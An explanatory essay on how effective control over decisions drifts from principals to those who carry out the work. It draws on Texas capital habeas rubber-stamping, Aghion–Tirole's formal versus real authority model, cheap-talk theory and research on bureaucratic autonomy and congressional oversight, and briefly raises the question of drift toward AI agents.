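# How decision authority drifts toward whoever executes the work

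## What it means for decision authority to drift

Authority drift happens when effective control over decisions shifts from the person or body entitled to make them to whoever carries out the work, without anyone deciding to hand over that entitlement. Scholars have studied it for about a century under other names. Political scientists write about bureaucratic autonomy, and economists write about the gap between formal and real authority. The settings range from ministries and law courts to outsourced services and army supply. Organisations now also give long tasks to AI agents (AI systems that use tools and take actions over many steps), which raises the question of whether authority drifts to software too.

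Death penalty cases in Texas show that the person who signs a decision may not be the one who makes it. A prisoner on death row can ask the trial court to review the case, for instance because the defence lawyer failed to investigate important evidence. State law makes the judge the finder of fact. Both sides file proposed findings, which the judge is supposed to weigh before issuing the court's own. Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, collected the files for Harris County, which includes Houston, from 1995 onward. Prosecutors proposed denying relief in 191 sets of findings, and judges adopted 183 of them (96%) word for word. In 167, the judges left even the heading unchanged, so the court's official findings still carry the title of the prosecution's proposal. One judge signed sixty-one findings on the day they arrived,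 and another signed a set six days before the prosecutors filed it.

Courts outside Houston have done the same. The Death Penalty Information Center, a US non-profit, describes an Alabama case in which the state courts adopted an 89-page order one business day after the attorney general's office sent it. The title still contained the word "proposed". The Center points out that once a court signs such an order, the findings become the court's own and later courts must defer to them.

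These cases are unusual because the drafter is one of the two litigants rather than a member of the judge's staff. The Harris County files begin in 1995 and include no earlier period in which judges wrote their own findings. They therefore show a gap between who has the right to decide and who actually decides, but not whether that gap ever widened.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

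The principal is the person or body that others work for and that has the right to decide. The executor is whoever carries out the work, such as an official, a contractor, a supplier or an AI agent. (Economists call the executor the "agent", which is confusing now that the word also means software.) *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Many people have the right without the control. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send up. The executives are then rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it.

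Aghion and Tirole were following the German sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy appears in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968). Weber's modern official owns nothing that he administers. The state owns the money, the equipment and the post itself, whereas an English army officer could still buy his commission well into the nineteenth century. Yet Weber thought a fully developed bureaucracy normally had enormous power. A king, parliament or electorate meets the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert", and officials widen that advantage by keeping what they know to themselves.

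In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the American social scientist Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, then asked what limits a rational employment contract would put on the employer. A worker who takes a job lets the boss choose the tasks, but only from a certain set, which Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance", and will not follow orders outside it.

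Simon had employees in mind, but his definition also applies when the person with the formal power to decide defers to someone else. A judge who signs whatever the prosecutor sends is accepting the prosecutor's authority in Simon's sense, because she lets another person's decision guide her behaviour regardless of its merits. The relation can also change over time. Baudry and Tinel, two French economists, note that employees accept the employer's authority when they sign the contract, but then build up skills and resources on the job that reshape the balance of power.

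### Whose choice happens when the two disagree

The person with real authority over a decision is the one whose choice is carried out when principal and executor would choose differently. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but by Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur, and the decrees came to nothing. Weber gives the episode a single sentence, so it is more an illustration than evidence, but it shows officials prevailing in an open disagreement with a king they had no right to overrule.

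Carpenter (2001) gives a better documented case in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*. He counts an agency as autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians defer to it even though they would have preferred something else. Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the House and arguably the most powerful politician in the country, had denounced the plan on the House floor. Pinchot won over scientists, newspapers, women's clubs and western ranchers' organisations, and in 1905 Congress moved the reserves to his department. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees, and Cannon's allies complained that a forester was making law. The transfer was an open grant of formal authority, since Congress voted for it, but the fees are closer to drift because nobody had contemplated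 them in the 1905 act.

Doing the work does not always bring control, though. The Interior Department of the same period held vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal. On pensions, it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. Weber argued that if being indispensable conferred power, slaves would have held it wherever an economy ran on slave labour. Simon (1997) observed in *Administrative Behavior* that although the machine gunner does the fighting, the major probably has more influence on the battle because he decides the gunner's position and target.

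Open conflicts are rare, and approval rates alone cannot show whether authority has drifted. Suppose a principal approves 97% of what an executor proposes. The executor may have learned what she likes and propose nothing else, or she may have stopped reading the proposals. Let *d* be the share of proposals she would reject on a careful reading, and *r* the share she reads carefully, chosen at random. She then rejects *d* × *r* of all proposals.

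- With *d* = 3% and *r* = 100%, she rejects 3%, and nothing unwanted gets past her.
- With *d* = 30% and *r* = 10%, she also rejects 3%, but 27% of everything the executor proposes goes ahead although she would have stopped it.

The approval rate is 97% in both cases. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, describes the same problem in research on government agencies and credits the point to the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins. If politicians never reverse an agency's decisions, the agency may be so responsive that they never need to, or so autonomous that they can't, and the two look identical.

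Separating *d* from *r* takes other evidence. In Harris County, the signing dates and the untouched headings are evidence about *r*, since it is hard to believe that anyone weighed sixty-one contested findings in what was left of a day. There is less evidence about *d*, although Steiker and colleagues found that judges had adopted some findings that the trial record plainly contradicts. A judge who has formed no view of her own cannot disagree with anyone, so for her we have to consider what she would have chosen if she had known what there was to know.

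Disagreements are visible one level up, at the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, which alone can grant relief in these cases. A 2002 study by the Texas Defender Service found that it adopted the trial court's findings 92% of the time, and Steiker and colleagues call this rubber-stamping too. But they also cite four cases in which a Harris County judge recommended relief and the appeals court refused it (the US Supreme Court later reversed one of the refusals). The appeals court therefore kept real authority over the outcome when the two courts disagreed, even though it took nearly all its facts from the trial court.

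### What drift is not

A gap between formal and real authority counts as drift only if it has grown over time without anyone deciding to transfer the right to decide.

Deliberate delegation is not drift because it fails the second condition. Aghion and Tirole treat it as a bargain in which the principal knowingly gives up some control to get more initiative from the executor. For example, a board that gives a manager the final say on hiring has delegated that decision. If the manager also starts setting everyone's salary, and after a few years the board no longer asks about it, authority over salaries has drifted. Using discretion, the range of choices that instructions leave open, is not drift either. Caughey and colleagues quote Carpenter's distinction between discretion, which is part of the arrangement politicians make with an agency, and autonomy, which lies outside it.

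Shirking means withholding effort. A clerk who leaves half the files unopened cheats his employer, but he doesn't make policy unless the unopened files always happen to belong to the same kind of applicant. In a usurpation, the executor openly claims or seizes the right to decide, at an identifiable moment. The line between usurpation and drift can blur. Weber writes that councils of elders such as the Roman Senate began by merely advising the ruler and often "usurped actual power" because they outlasted one ruler after another. Although Weber calls this usurpation, a change that slow looks more like drift.

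Plain error is probably the most common thing that looks like drifting authority but isn't. Suppose a builder misreads a drawing and puts a wall in the wrong place. Neither he nor his client wanted it there, and once she notices, she can make him move it. If she can no longer notice such errors, or her corrections no longer last, she has lost some of her authority over the work.

### Three hard examples

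A patient under anaesthetic can't make decisions, but has delegated authority to the surgeon rather than let it drift. The patient chose whether to have the operation and could have refused it, even though the surgeon knows far more and might have disagreed. The surgeon chooses how to operate because the patient knowingly handed over that part of the decision by signing the consent form. Authority would have drifted if it had shifted over time, as it does when a patient with a long illness used to weigh each treatment and now signs the forms without reading them.

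Suppose a minister has accepted every recommendation for ten years, and all of them were good. Nobody could tell from the record whether this minister reads each paper and would have rejected a bad one, or would have signed that too. A minister who would sign anything has lost real authority, but the loss does no harm until the adviser retires and a worse one takes over. The case is harder if the adviser has taught the minister what to want, because they would then agree even about a paper the minister would have rejected ten years ago. Caughey and colleagues regard such changes in politicians' preferences, when officials cause them, as autonomy "of the deepest sort". The disagreement test misses them unless one goes back to what the minister wanted before the advice began. Even then, it may be impossible to tell whether the adviser captured the minister or the minister simply learned something.

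Some executors, such as a payroll program, have no preferences. They can still make decisions in the sense Simon uses in *Administrative Behavior*, where a "decision" is any process, conscious or not, that narrows the many possible actions to the one that occurs. Even the trained movement of a typist's finger counts. The test for these executors changes slightly. We compare the outcome with what the principal would have chosen and ask whether she could enforce her own choice. If she could not, she has lost control.

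Whether a principal has lost control is a separate question from who has gained it. Weber thought that a bureaucratic apparatus works for anybody who gets hold of it, so an occupying enemy need only replace the top officials. Bismarck had made his fellow ministers wholly dependent on him, and was surprised that they carried on calmly after he resigned. Control of such an apparatus may pass to whoever sets it up, or to nobody in particular. One can ask whether a principal has lost control to an AI agent without first settling the disputed question of whether AI agents have aims of their own.

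### Why it happens, and when it helps

Drift can leave the principal better off, depending largely on congruence, which is how far the executor's preferred choice also serves the principal. A principal with too many decisions to make will make some of them badly, and Aghion and Tirole argue that executors show more initiative when they have more real authority. Harvey Wiley, head of the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, campaigned for twenty years for a national food and drug law, over Cannon's opposition. Congress let Wiley and his associates write the act it passed in 1906. That act began the regulation that the Food and Drug Administration now carries out, which most people who buy medicine probably consider a benefit.

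Four mechanisms move real authority toward executors. The executor usually knows more about the options, so a principal who cannot check them does better to approve the executor's choice than to guess. No set of instructions covers every case, so the executor always has some discretion. A principal who stops doing the work gradually loses the in-house skill to specify it and judge the result. Finally, when replacing the executor would be more trouble than accepting its choices, the principal keeps the executor, and both parties know this.

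Executors also help decide which options count as feasible, and this can matter even when the principal is attentive and chooses freely. Suppose a general picks one of three plans of attack. The supply officers had already ruled out a fourth because there weren't enough trucks or fuel, so the general never saw the plan they might have liked best.

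## Why the better-informed party ends up deciding

Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of a principal who can't check every option herself and has to decide when to take the executor's word. In the model, real authority can move to the executor even though the principal makes no mistakes.

### Projects, effort and congruence

In the simplest version of the model, a principal (she) hires an executor (he) to look for a project. There are at least three candidates, which at first look identical to both. Only two are worth considering. One would give the principal a profit *B*, and one would give the executor a private benefit *b*, such as an easier job or better career prospects. The probability that these are the same project is *α*, the measure of congruence. Every other candidate would do harm, and doing nothing yields zero.

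Each party then decides how hard to study the candidates. The principal learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The executor learns the same with probability *e*. Raising these probabilities costs effort, *g*(*E*) for her and *h*(*e*) for him, and each further increase costs more than the last. The executor then makes a recommendation and the principal decides, with three possible outcomes:

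- With probability *E*, the principal knows the payoffs and picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the executor knows. He recommends his favourite and she approves it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither knows, and nothing happens.

The executor has real authority when only he knows the payoffs. If the principal refuses his proposal, she gets nothing, and if she picks another project at random, she may choose a disastrous one. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, so she approves it. This assumes that his favourite is never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some of his options would lose her money, she can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules those out.

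Adding up the outcomes gives each side's expected payoff:

Principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Executor: *Eαb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *h*(*e*)

### How each side's effort discourages the other's

Suppose the principal studies slightly harder. In the extra cases where she learns the payoffs, she gets *B*, whereas by relying on the executor she would have got *eαB* on average. Her gain is therefore (1 − *αe*)*B* per unit of *E*, and she should keep going until a further unit costs just as much. The executor's study pays off only when the principal has learned nothing, so his gain per unit of *e* is (1 − *E*)*b*. Writing *g*′ and *h*′ for the cost of a little more effort, the two conditions are:

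(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

(1 − *E*)*b* = *h*′(*e*)

The principal studies less when the executor knows more or when she can trust him more. The executor studies less when she is likely to know the answer already. So if he becomes better informed, she studies less, which encourages him to learn still more.

As an example, let *B* = *b* = 1, with purely illustrative costs of 0.75*E*² for the principal and (*c*/2)*e*² for the executor. The conditions become 1 − *αe* = 1.5*E* and 1 − *E* = *ce*, which have the following solutions.

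| Executor's cost *c* | Congruence *α* | *E* | *e* | Executor decides | Nothing happens | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 10% | 35% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 51% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 17% | 24% | 0.38 |

When learning takes the executor half as much effort, his share of the decisions rises from 10% to 51%. His share would have risen only to 21% if the principal had kept studying as hard as before, so most of the increase comes from the two sides adjusting to each other. Projects that she would not have chosen go ahead in 10% of cases, up from 2%. She is still better off, because fewer cases end with no project and she studies less. If congruence is only 0.3, she studies much harder and the executor decides 17% of the time.

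The model is static. It compares one situation with another, so authority drifts only if something moves an organisation from the first to the second, for example if the executor needs less effort to become informed as he gains experience. The principal also learns from experience. Aghion and Tirole remark that a boss who gets better at monitoring the same subordinates will interfere more, and that a slow-growing firm may stifle its staff for this reason. Authority can thus move in either direction, depending partly on who learns faster.

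The discouraging effect also depends on the kind of checking. Here both sides search for a good project, and the principal's search can make the executor's redundant. When both know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, more checking makes people behave better.

### Six things that give subordinates more say

Aghion and Tirole list six factors that raise a subordinate's real authority while the boss keeps the formal right to decide: overload, urgency, performance measurement, multiple superiors, reputation and lenient rules.

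Overload is the simplest reason. Suppose the principal in the example (with *c* = 1 and *α* = 0.8) takes on a second, identical executor, and her cost depends on her total effort across both. She now learns the payoffs in only 9% of each executor's cases, down from 29%, and the executors decide 83% of the time. Aghion and Tirole argue that a well-run firm will always overload its managers somewhat, because a busy boss can credibly promise not to interfere. They add that she would rather spend the time on leisure, but nobody would believe she'd stay away from work.

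Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of study costs sales, so the principal looks only briefly or approves at once. An executor with an unwelcome proposal might therefore submit it late, although the lateness could make the principal suspicious. Company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have little choice but to approve.

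Better performance measurement lets the principal pay the executor a bonus when a project makes a profit. The executor then studies more because he has more to gain, and the principal studies less because she keeps less of the profit. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters mostly left the mature businesses alone under strict budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

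Having several superiors has a less predictable effect. Co-owners who share the profit tend to leave the studying to one another, which helps the executor. If superiors want different things, the executor may be able to play them off against each other, or each may check him more closely and veto more. Government agencies with several political masters are the obvious place to look for these effects.

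A superior may also want a reputation for intervening only when it matters, so she lets small decisions stand even when she knows she would have chosen differently. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, and it is closer to informal delegation because she knowingly gives up control.

The paper's abstract mentions lenient rules, but no section is devoted to them. The closest discussion is of arrangements where the executor can start work without approval and the principal can stop it later at some loss to herself. She will then tolerate any choice that harms her less than stopping the work would.

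These are predictions from theory, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that systematic evidence is hard to gather. They suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek.

### When the principal cannot check what she hears

Executors often know things they can't prove, and these are often matters of degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) finds that when an informed party advises a decision-maker whose aims differ somewhat from his own, he reports only a rough range in which the truth lies.

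Suppose an official knows how much a road repair needs, while his principal knows only that any amount from nothing to $100,000 is equally likely. He always wants to spend $10,000 more than she would. If she believed his figures, he would add $10,000 to each. She would expect this and subtract it, he would add more, and soon she would learn nothing from his exact figures. But he can credibly say whether a job is small (under $30,000) or large, and she then grants that range's midpoint, either $15,000 or $65,000. An official whose job needs exactly $30,000 wants $40,000, which is equally far from both grants, so neither he nor anyone else gains by lying about the size.

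The numbers follow from a formula that *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) derives for this kind of case. The maximum number of workable size classes falls as the official's bias grows. At a bias of $1,000 there can be at most seven, and at $25,000 or more he can't credibly tell her anything.

The principal could also let the official set the budget. He would overspend by $10,000 every time, but this is better for her than the rough reports, which leave a typical (root-mean-square) error of about $17,600. With a bias of $1,000, he would overspend by $1,000, while the reports would leave an error of about $5,700. She should ignore him and grant $50,000 for every job only when his bias exceeds about $29,000. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal should delegate outright when the conflict of interest is small compared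 with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

A principal who keeps the right to set the budget but always grants what the official asks ends up with the same budgets as one who delegates the decision outright, and for the same reason, though outright delegation isn't drift. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI tools that support managers' decisions. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if the managers still sign off.

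People in experiments hold on to authority more than this theory predicts. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, managers could choose one of three projects after hearing from a worker who knew which was best, or let the worker choose from all three or a shorter list. Both wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations, but their interests clashed in the fourth. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the worker's message, and delegation showed no significant steady rise or fall as interests became more closely aligned. Those who delegated allowed fewer options when a clash was more likely.

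Principals had some reason to keep the decision, because workers almost always told the truth when the two sides' interests matched and distorted it mainly when they clashed. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also point out that Dessein's result need not hold in such settings, where the size of the conflict depends on what the worker knows. A principal who keeps the final say can therefore get fairly good information, but it is least reliable when she most needs to overrule the worker.

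### How authority builds up over time

Inside a firm, a boss can usually take back any decision she has let a subordinate make. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) therefore treats a subordinate's authority as a loan that lasts only as long as the boss keeps an informal promise not to interfere. She keeps it if she would lose more in future cooperation by breaking it than she would gain today. She is most tempted to break it when she can see that a proposal is bad for her, so she may be better off not examining proposals.

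Such promises can accumulate. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) models an owner who repeatedly relies on an employee with his own preferences. An early version, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), covers the case where she can't pay him for good decisions. In each period she either picks a safe project herself or lets him choose. Her favourite project is available only some of the time, and only he can see when. If he picks his own favourite, she can't tell whether he passed over hers or it was unavailable.

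The principal's best strategy is to reward the better-informed agent with future control. She starts by letting him choose projects, keeps track of how often he picks her favourite, and delays any reward or punishment for as long as she can. If he does well, she eventually lets him choose permanently. If he does badly, she takes the choice away for good or ends the relationship. Either way, she stops benefiting from what he knows, and profits fall. The arrangement does not become fixed in this way if she can see which projects were available, or if the two can freely pay each other.

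Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power in an Organization* (2017) illustrates the theory with the Sears mail-order catalogue. The catalogue had once brought in a large part of the retailer's revenue, and its division gained more power each year until the company's leaders could no longer overrule it. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, and outside analysts had been recommending for years that Sears spend its resources on its shops. The example fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Sears's leaders were keeping a promise, because they may have been slow or afraid of a fight.

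Whether power becomes permanent also depends on the model's assumptions. *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018) considers an executor who wants to fund every project. The principal rewards him for restraint by letting him fund some bad projects later, but she can't commit to rewarding him forever.

Carbonara (1999), in *The Optimal Allocation of Power in Organizations*, gives a different reason for authority to grow. In her model, the executor gets better at a task by doing it. Early in his career he works hard without much authority, because he will benefit for years from the skills he builds. As retirement approaches, that incentive weakens and the principal has to hand over more decisions to keep him working. She delegates deliberately at each step, but even if she never changed the formal arrangement, the executor's growing skill could still give him more real authority, as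 a falling *c* does in the Aghion–Tirole example. Carbonara also found that it can be best to delegate tasks on which the principal's and executor's interests match only moderately. If their interests match very closely, the executor may leave the work to the principal, knowing that she will choose what he wants anyway.

### If the principal chooses it, why is it a problem?

In the Aghion–Tirole model, the principal lets the executor decide more often because that is her best response. When learning becomes easier for him, she can't end up worse off, since she could keep studying as much as before, and his extra knowledge could only add a gain where she would otherwise have had none. It would be odd to object to this kind of drift, which probably accounts for much of the authority that experienced staff and specialist suppliers have.

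She can misjudge congruence. Suppose *c* is 1 and she believes *α* is 0.8 when it is 0.3. She studies too little and approves too much, but in the original example this hardly matters, because the executor works harder when she leaves him alone. She gets 0.378, compared with 0.380 if she had known the true *α*.

The result is different if bad projects do damage. Suppose a project the principal doesn't want gives her a payoff of −1 instead of 0. If she believes *α* is 0.8, she expects to gain 0.6 on average from approving an unchecked proposal. She lets the executor decide in 31% of cases and expects an overall payoff of 0.48. If *α* is really 0.4, she loses 0.2 on average from each unchecked approval, and her overall payoff is only 0.23. If she had known the true value, she would have refused everything she hadn't studied herself and got 0.33.

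She might discover her mistake by comparing the executor's favourite with her own, but only when both have studied the projects. In the original example with *c* = 1 and *α* = 0.8, that happens in 20% of cases, and in 8% once she has a second executor to supervise. Results can also correct her if they arrive quickly and are clear enough. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continuously adjust an AI system's authority as they learn about it. This requires a steady supply of evidence, and a principal gets less of it once she stops studying the projects herself.

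The other danger is that learning becomes harder for a principal who has stopped doing it, for instance because the staff who knew how to judge the work have left. If her cost doubles to 1.5*E*² in the earlier example, where unwanted projects are merely worthless, and *α* stays at 0.8, her payoff rises from 0.63 to 0.74 because the executor takes more initiative. He now makes 83% of the decisions.

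Then congruence falls to 0.3, perhaps because a new owner has bought the contractor. A principal whose costs had stayed low would cut the executor's share of control from 51% to 17% and get 0.38. The principal whose costs had doubled can cut the executor's share only to 55%, and gets 0.32. Compared with keeping her costs low, she gained about 0.11 a year before the fall and loses about 0.06 a year after it, so letting her skills go could still have been worth it. But if unwanted projects cost her 1 and *α* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, she gains 0.06 a year at first and loses 0.17 a year afterwards.

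A principal who could foresee this would study more now than seems worthwhile, because it would leave her better off later. Someone who decides year by year, or who expects to leave before the bad years, has little reason to do so. In the model, the principal who saves effort by not studying is also the one harmed by a bad choice. In Harris County, judges saved time by signing what the prosecutors had drafted, but any mistakes harmed the prisoners.

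## Discretion in government agencies and the attempts to limit it

In the models of the last section, the principal protects herself mainly by studying the options. A legislature can also write instructions in advance, but officials keep some discretion however detailed the statute is. In *Discretionary Justice*, the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis (1969) held that an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on his power leave him free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing. The word "effective" matters because if the law obliges a police officer to arrest every offender but nobody checks, the officer still chooses whom to arrest.

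If a state pays heating grants to households "in serious need", officials have to decide what serious need is. The legislature could set an income limit of $20,000 instead, but officials would still have to decide whether a lodger belongs to the household and whether to count last year's income or this month's. An amendment could settle both questions, but its wording would raise new ones. Even with a perfect text, officials would have to choose whom to help first if 500 people applied in November and the office could handle only 300 before spring.

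Legislators also leave gaps on purpose, because they are short of time or can't agree. The US Congress has delegated power widely for over a century. Postell (2023) notes that Supreme Court challenges to these delegations have had very little success in recent decades.

### The case that officials rule

The classic version of this argument is Weber's account of the amateur politician facing a trained official. As a remedy, he urged Germany in a 1918 essay to give its parliament the right to question officials and inspect their files. He compared this right to a whip that parliament would seldom need, because officials would account for themselves properly once they knew parliament had it.

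In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the American economist William Niskanen, who had worked at the Pentagon, assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, since salary, staff and reputation tend to grow with it. The legislature knows how much it values the service but not how much the service costs to provide, and it has no other supplier. The bureau can therefore offer a whole programme for a total budget, rather than quote a price per unit, and the legislature must accept or reject the offer as a whole.

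Suppose each safety inspection costs $60. The first is worth $100 to the legislature, and each further one is worth a dollar less than the one before. A legislature that knew the cost would buy about 40 inspections, stopping when the next was worth no more than $60, and would come out about $800 ahead. The bureau instead offers 80 inspections for $4,800, or none. Eighty inspections are worth about $4,800 to the legislature, so it may as well accept, but it then buys twice as many as it wanted and gains almost nothing.

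The result depends heavily on which side has to reveal its position first. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, pointed out that legislators can hide how much they value inspections and make the bureau state a price per inspection before they choose how many to fund. The bureau then loses most of its advantage.

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1991), in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice*, questioned the motive instead. He argued that senior officials gain little from money that passes through their bureau to contractors, local councils or claimants. They would rather shape the bureau into a small, prestigious office close to ministers, do interesting policy work, and leave the routine work to someone else. Such officials might welcome cuts and outsourcing, which Niskanen's officials would resist. They would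 still push policy toward their own aims, so Dunleavy's reply mainly changes the direction in which they push it.

Most officials who exercise discretion never bargain over a budget. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how teachers, police officers and welfare workers develop routines to cope with vague goals and more cases than they can handle. A welfare office may make people queue, ask them for one more document, or start with the clients most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If the heating-grant office routinely processes complete applications first, it will favour people who are good at filling in forms, though neither the legislature nor anyone in the office chose that policy. This kind of drift doesn't require officials to have a hidden agenda, or even to notice what they are doing.

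The French sociologist Michel Crozier found a more deliberate version in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, which he described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (English edition 1964). Rules fixed almost everything there, including job assignments and advancement by seniority. Machine breakdowns were the one important event that no rule could settle, and only the maintenance workers could repair the machines. To keep it that way, they taught each other by word of mouth and didn't let production workers adjust the machines. The drawings and written instructions had disappeared from the plants. Production workers and supervisors both depended on the maintenance workers, and the supervisors knew too little to judge a repair.

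Crozier's conclusion suggests that adding rules may not end discretion, because when rules settle everything else, the people who control the remaining uncertainty have more to bargain with. The missing drawings may also be a sign that authority drifted over time, since the factories must once have had them.

### The case that legislators rule

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, sued the largest oil producers and cereal manufacturers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising and curbed the FTC's powers. The usual explanation was that the agency's officials had taken control of policy while Congress wasn't paying attention. Weingast and Moran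 argued in their 1982 article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that the FTC had been doing what its overseers in Congress wanted until those overseers changed.

The FTC answered to a Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs, where three senators who favoured consumer activism had long been influential. They held hearings on topics that the commission later took up, and as late as 1977 Congress criticised the FTC for moving too slowly. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman that year, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee.

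After the 1976 election the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six, and only two of the six had sat on it before. Weingast and Moran measured senators' views by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC still had many cases under way that the old subcommittee had encouraged.

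Weingast and Moran also compared the ratings with the cases that the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a recent consumer law, and a smaller share came under older laws, such as those on wool and fur labelling. This is better evidence than a count of hearings, because it tests whether the agency's choices followed its overseers' wishes. Weingast and Moran predicted that Truth-in-Lending cases would fall sharply after the subcommittee's turnover, but their case data stop in 1976, so they did not observe whether this happened.

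They argued that agencies follow the subcommittees that oversee them so closely that a few members, rather than Congress as a whole, can run an agency for the benefit of their own constituents. If so, the full Senate had lost control to some of its own members rather than to officials.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that legislators can control an agency they rarely examine because they let other people do the examining. Under what the paper calls police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. Under fire-alarm oversight, legislators give citizens and interest groups the right to see information, take part in decisions and go to court, and step in when somebody complains. Legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms. On patrol, they would spend most of their time on decisions that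 nobody minds, whereas voters may be grateful to a legislator who deals with their complaints.

Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators still have to decide to intervene after an alarm, and that scholars knew much less about those decisions than about the alarms. Legislators also have to decide whom to believe, because a factory owner who complains about an overzealous inspector has interests of his own. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue in *Learning from Oversight* that oversight can prevent delegation from becoming abdication but does not always do so. In their analysis, much depends on whether legislators have reason to trust what they hear, for instance because the informant shares their aims or would be penalized for lying.

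Fire alarms also depend on people knowing that they have lost something. An applicant who waits until spring for a heating grant may never learn that the office dealt with tidier forms first. Many of the clients Lipsky describes would hesitate to complain about an official whose help they will need again next month.

### Correcting officials and binding them in advance

A legislature may be unable to act on complaints even if it hears all of them. Political scientists call it "bureaucratic drift" when an agency moves policy away from what the politicians who passed the law agreed to. The term refers to a change in the content of policy, which can happen the day after the law passes, so it doesn't always involve a gradual shift of authority. But the reason agencies get away with bureaucratic drift also applies to gradual shifts of authority.

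Suppose politicians disagree about how strict a clean-air law should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The House of Representatives wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they compromise on 50. The agency's officials prefer 70 and write their rules accordingly. Both chambers would like to bring the rules back to 50, but the president would veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Officials can choose anything from 30 to 70 without provoking a new law. They can't go beyond 70, because then all three would agree on a correction. If the three had wanted 45, 50 and 55, officials could have chosen only from 45 to 55, a range a quarter as wide.

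Courts can narrow the gap by holding the agency to the original law. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle (1989) noted a second danger, "coalitional drift", in which later politicians want something different from what the original ones agreed to. This happened to the FTC when its subcommittee changed. Protecting a law against one danger tends to expose it to the other, since a tightly controlled agency will follow current politicians even when they depart from the original agreement.

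McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, jointly nicknamed "McNollgast", argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that legislators constrain officials beforehand through procedure because correcting them afterwards is so uncertain. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, as summarised in Michael Asimow's *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, requires an agency to announce a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone interested and explain the basis of the final version. Affected groups therefore learn of a proposed rule before officials have committed themselves, and have time to call a legislator.

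Procedures can also favour one side. An American drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress passed it in 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Even a determined head of the agency would have struggled to restrict many chemicals under that rule. Congress could therefore limit the agency without knowing who would run it or which chemicals would come up.

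Two tests have produced evidence against the idea that procedures keep agencies faithful. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied a reform of how Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pays doctors. Congress meant the reform to help some doctors at others' expense. After the public comments, the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Congress may still have had substantial influence over the agency, but apparently not through the comment procedure.

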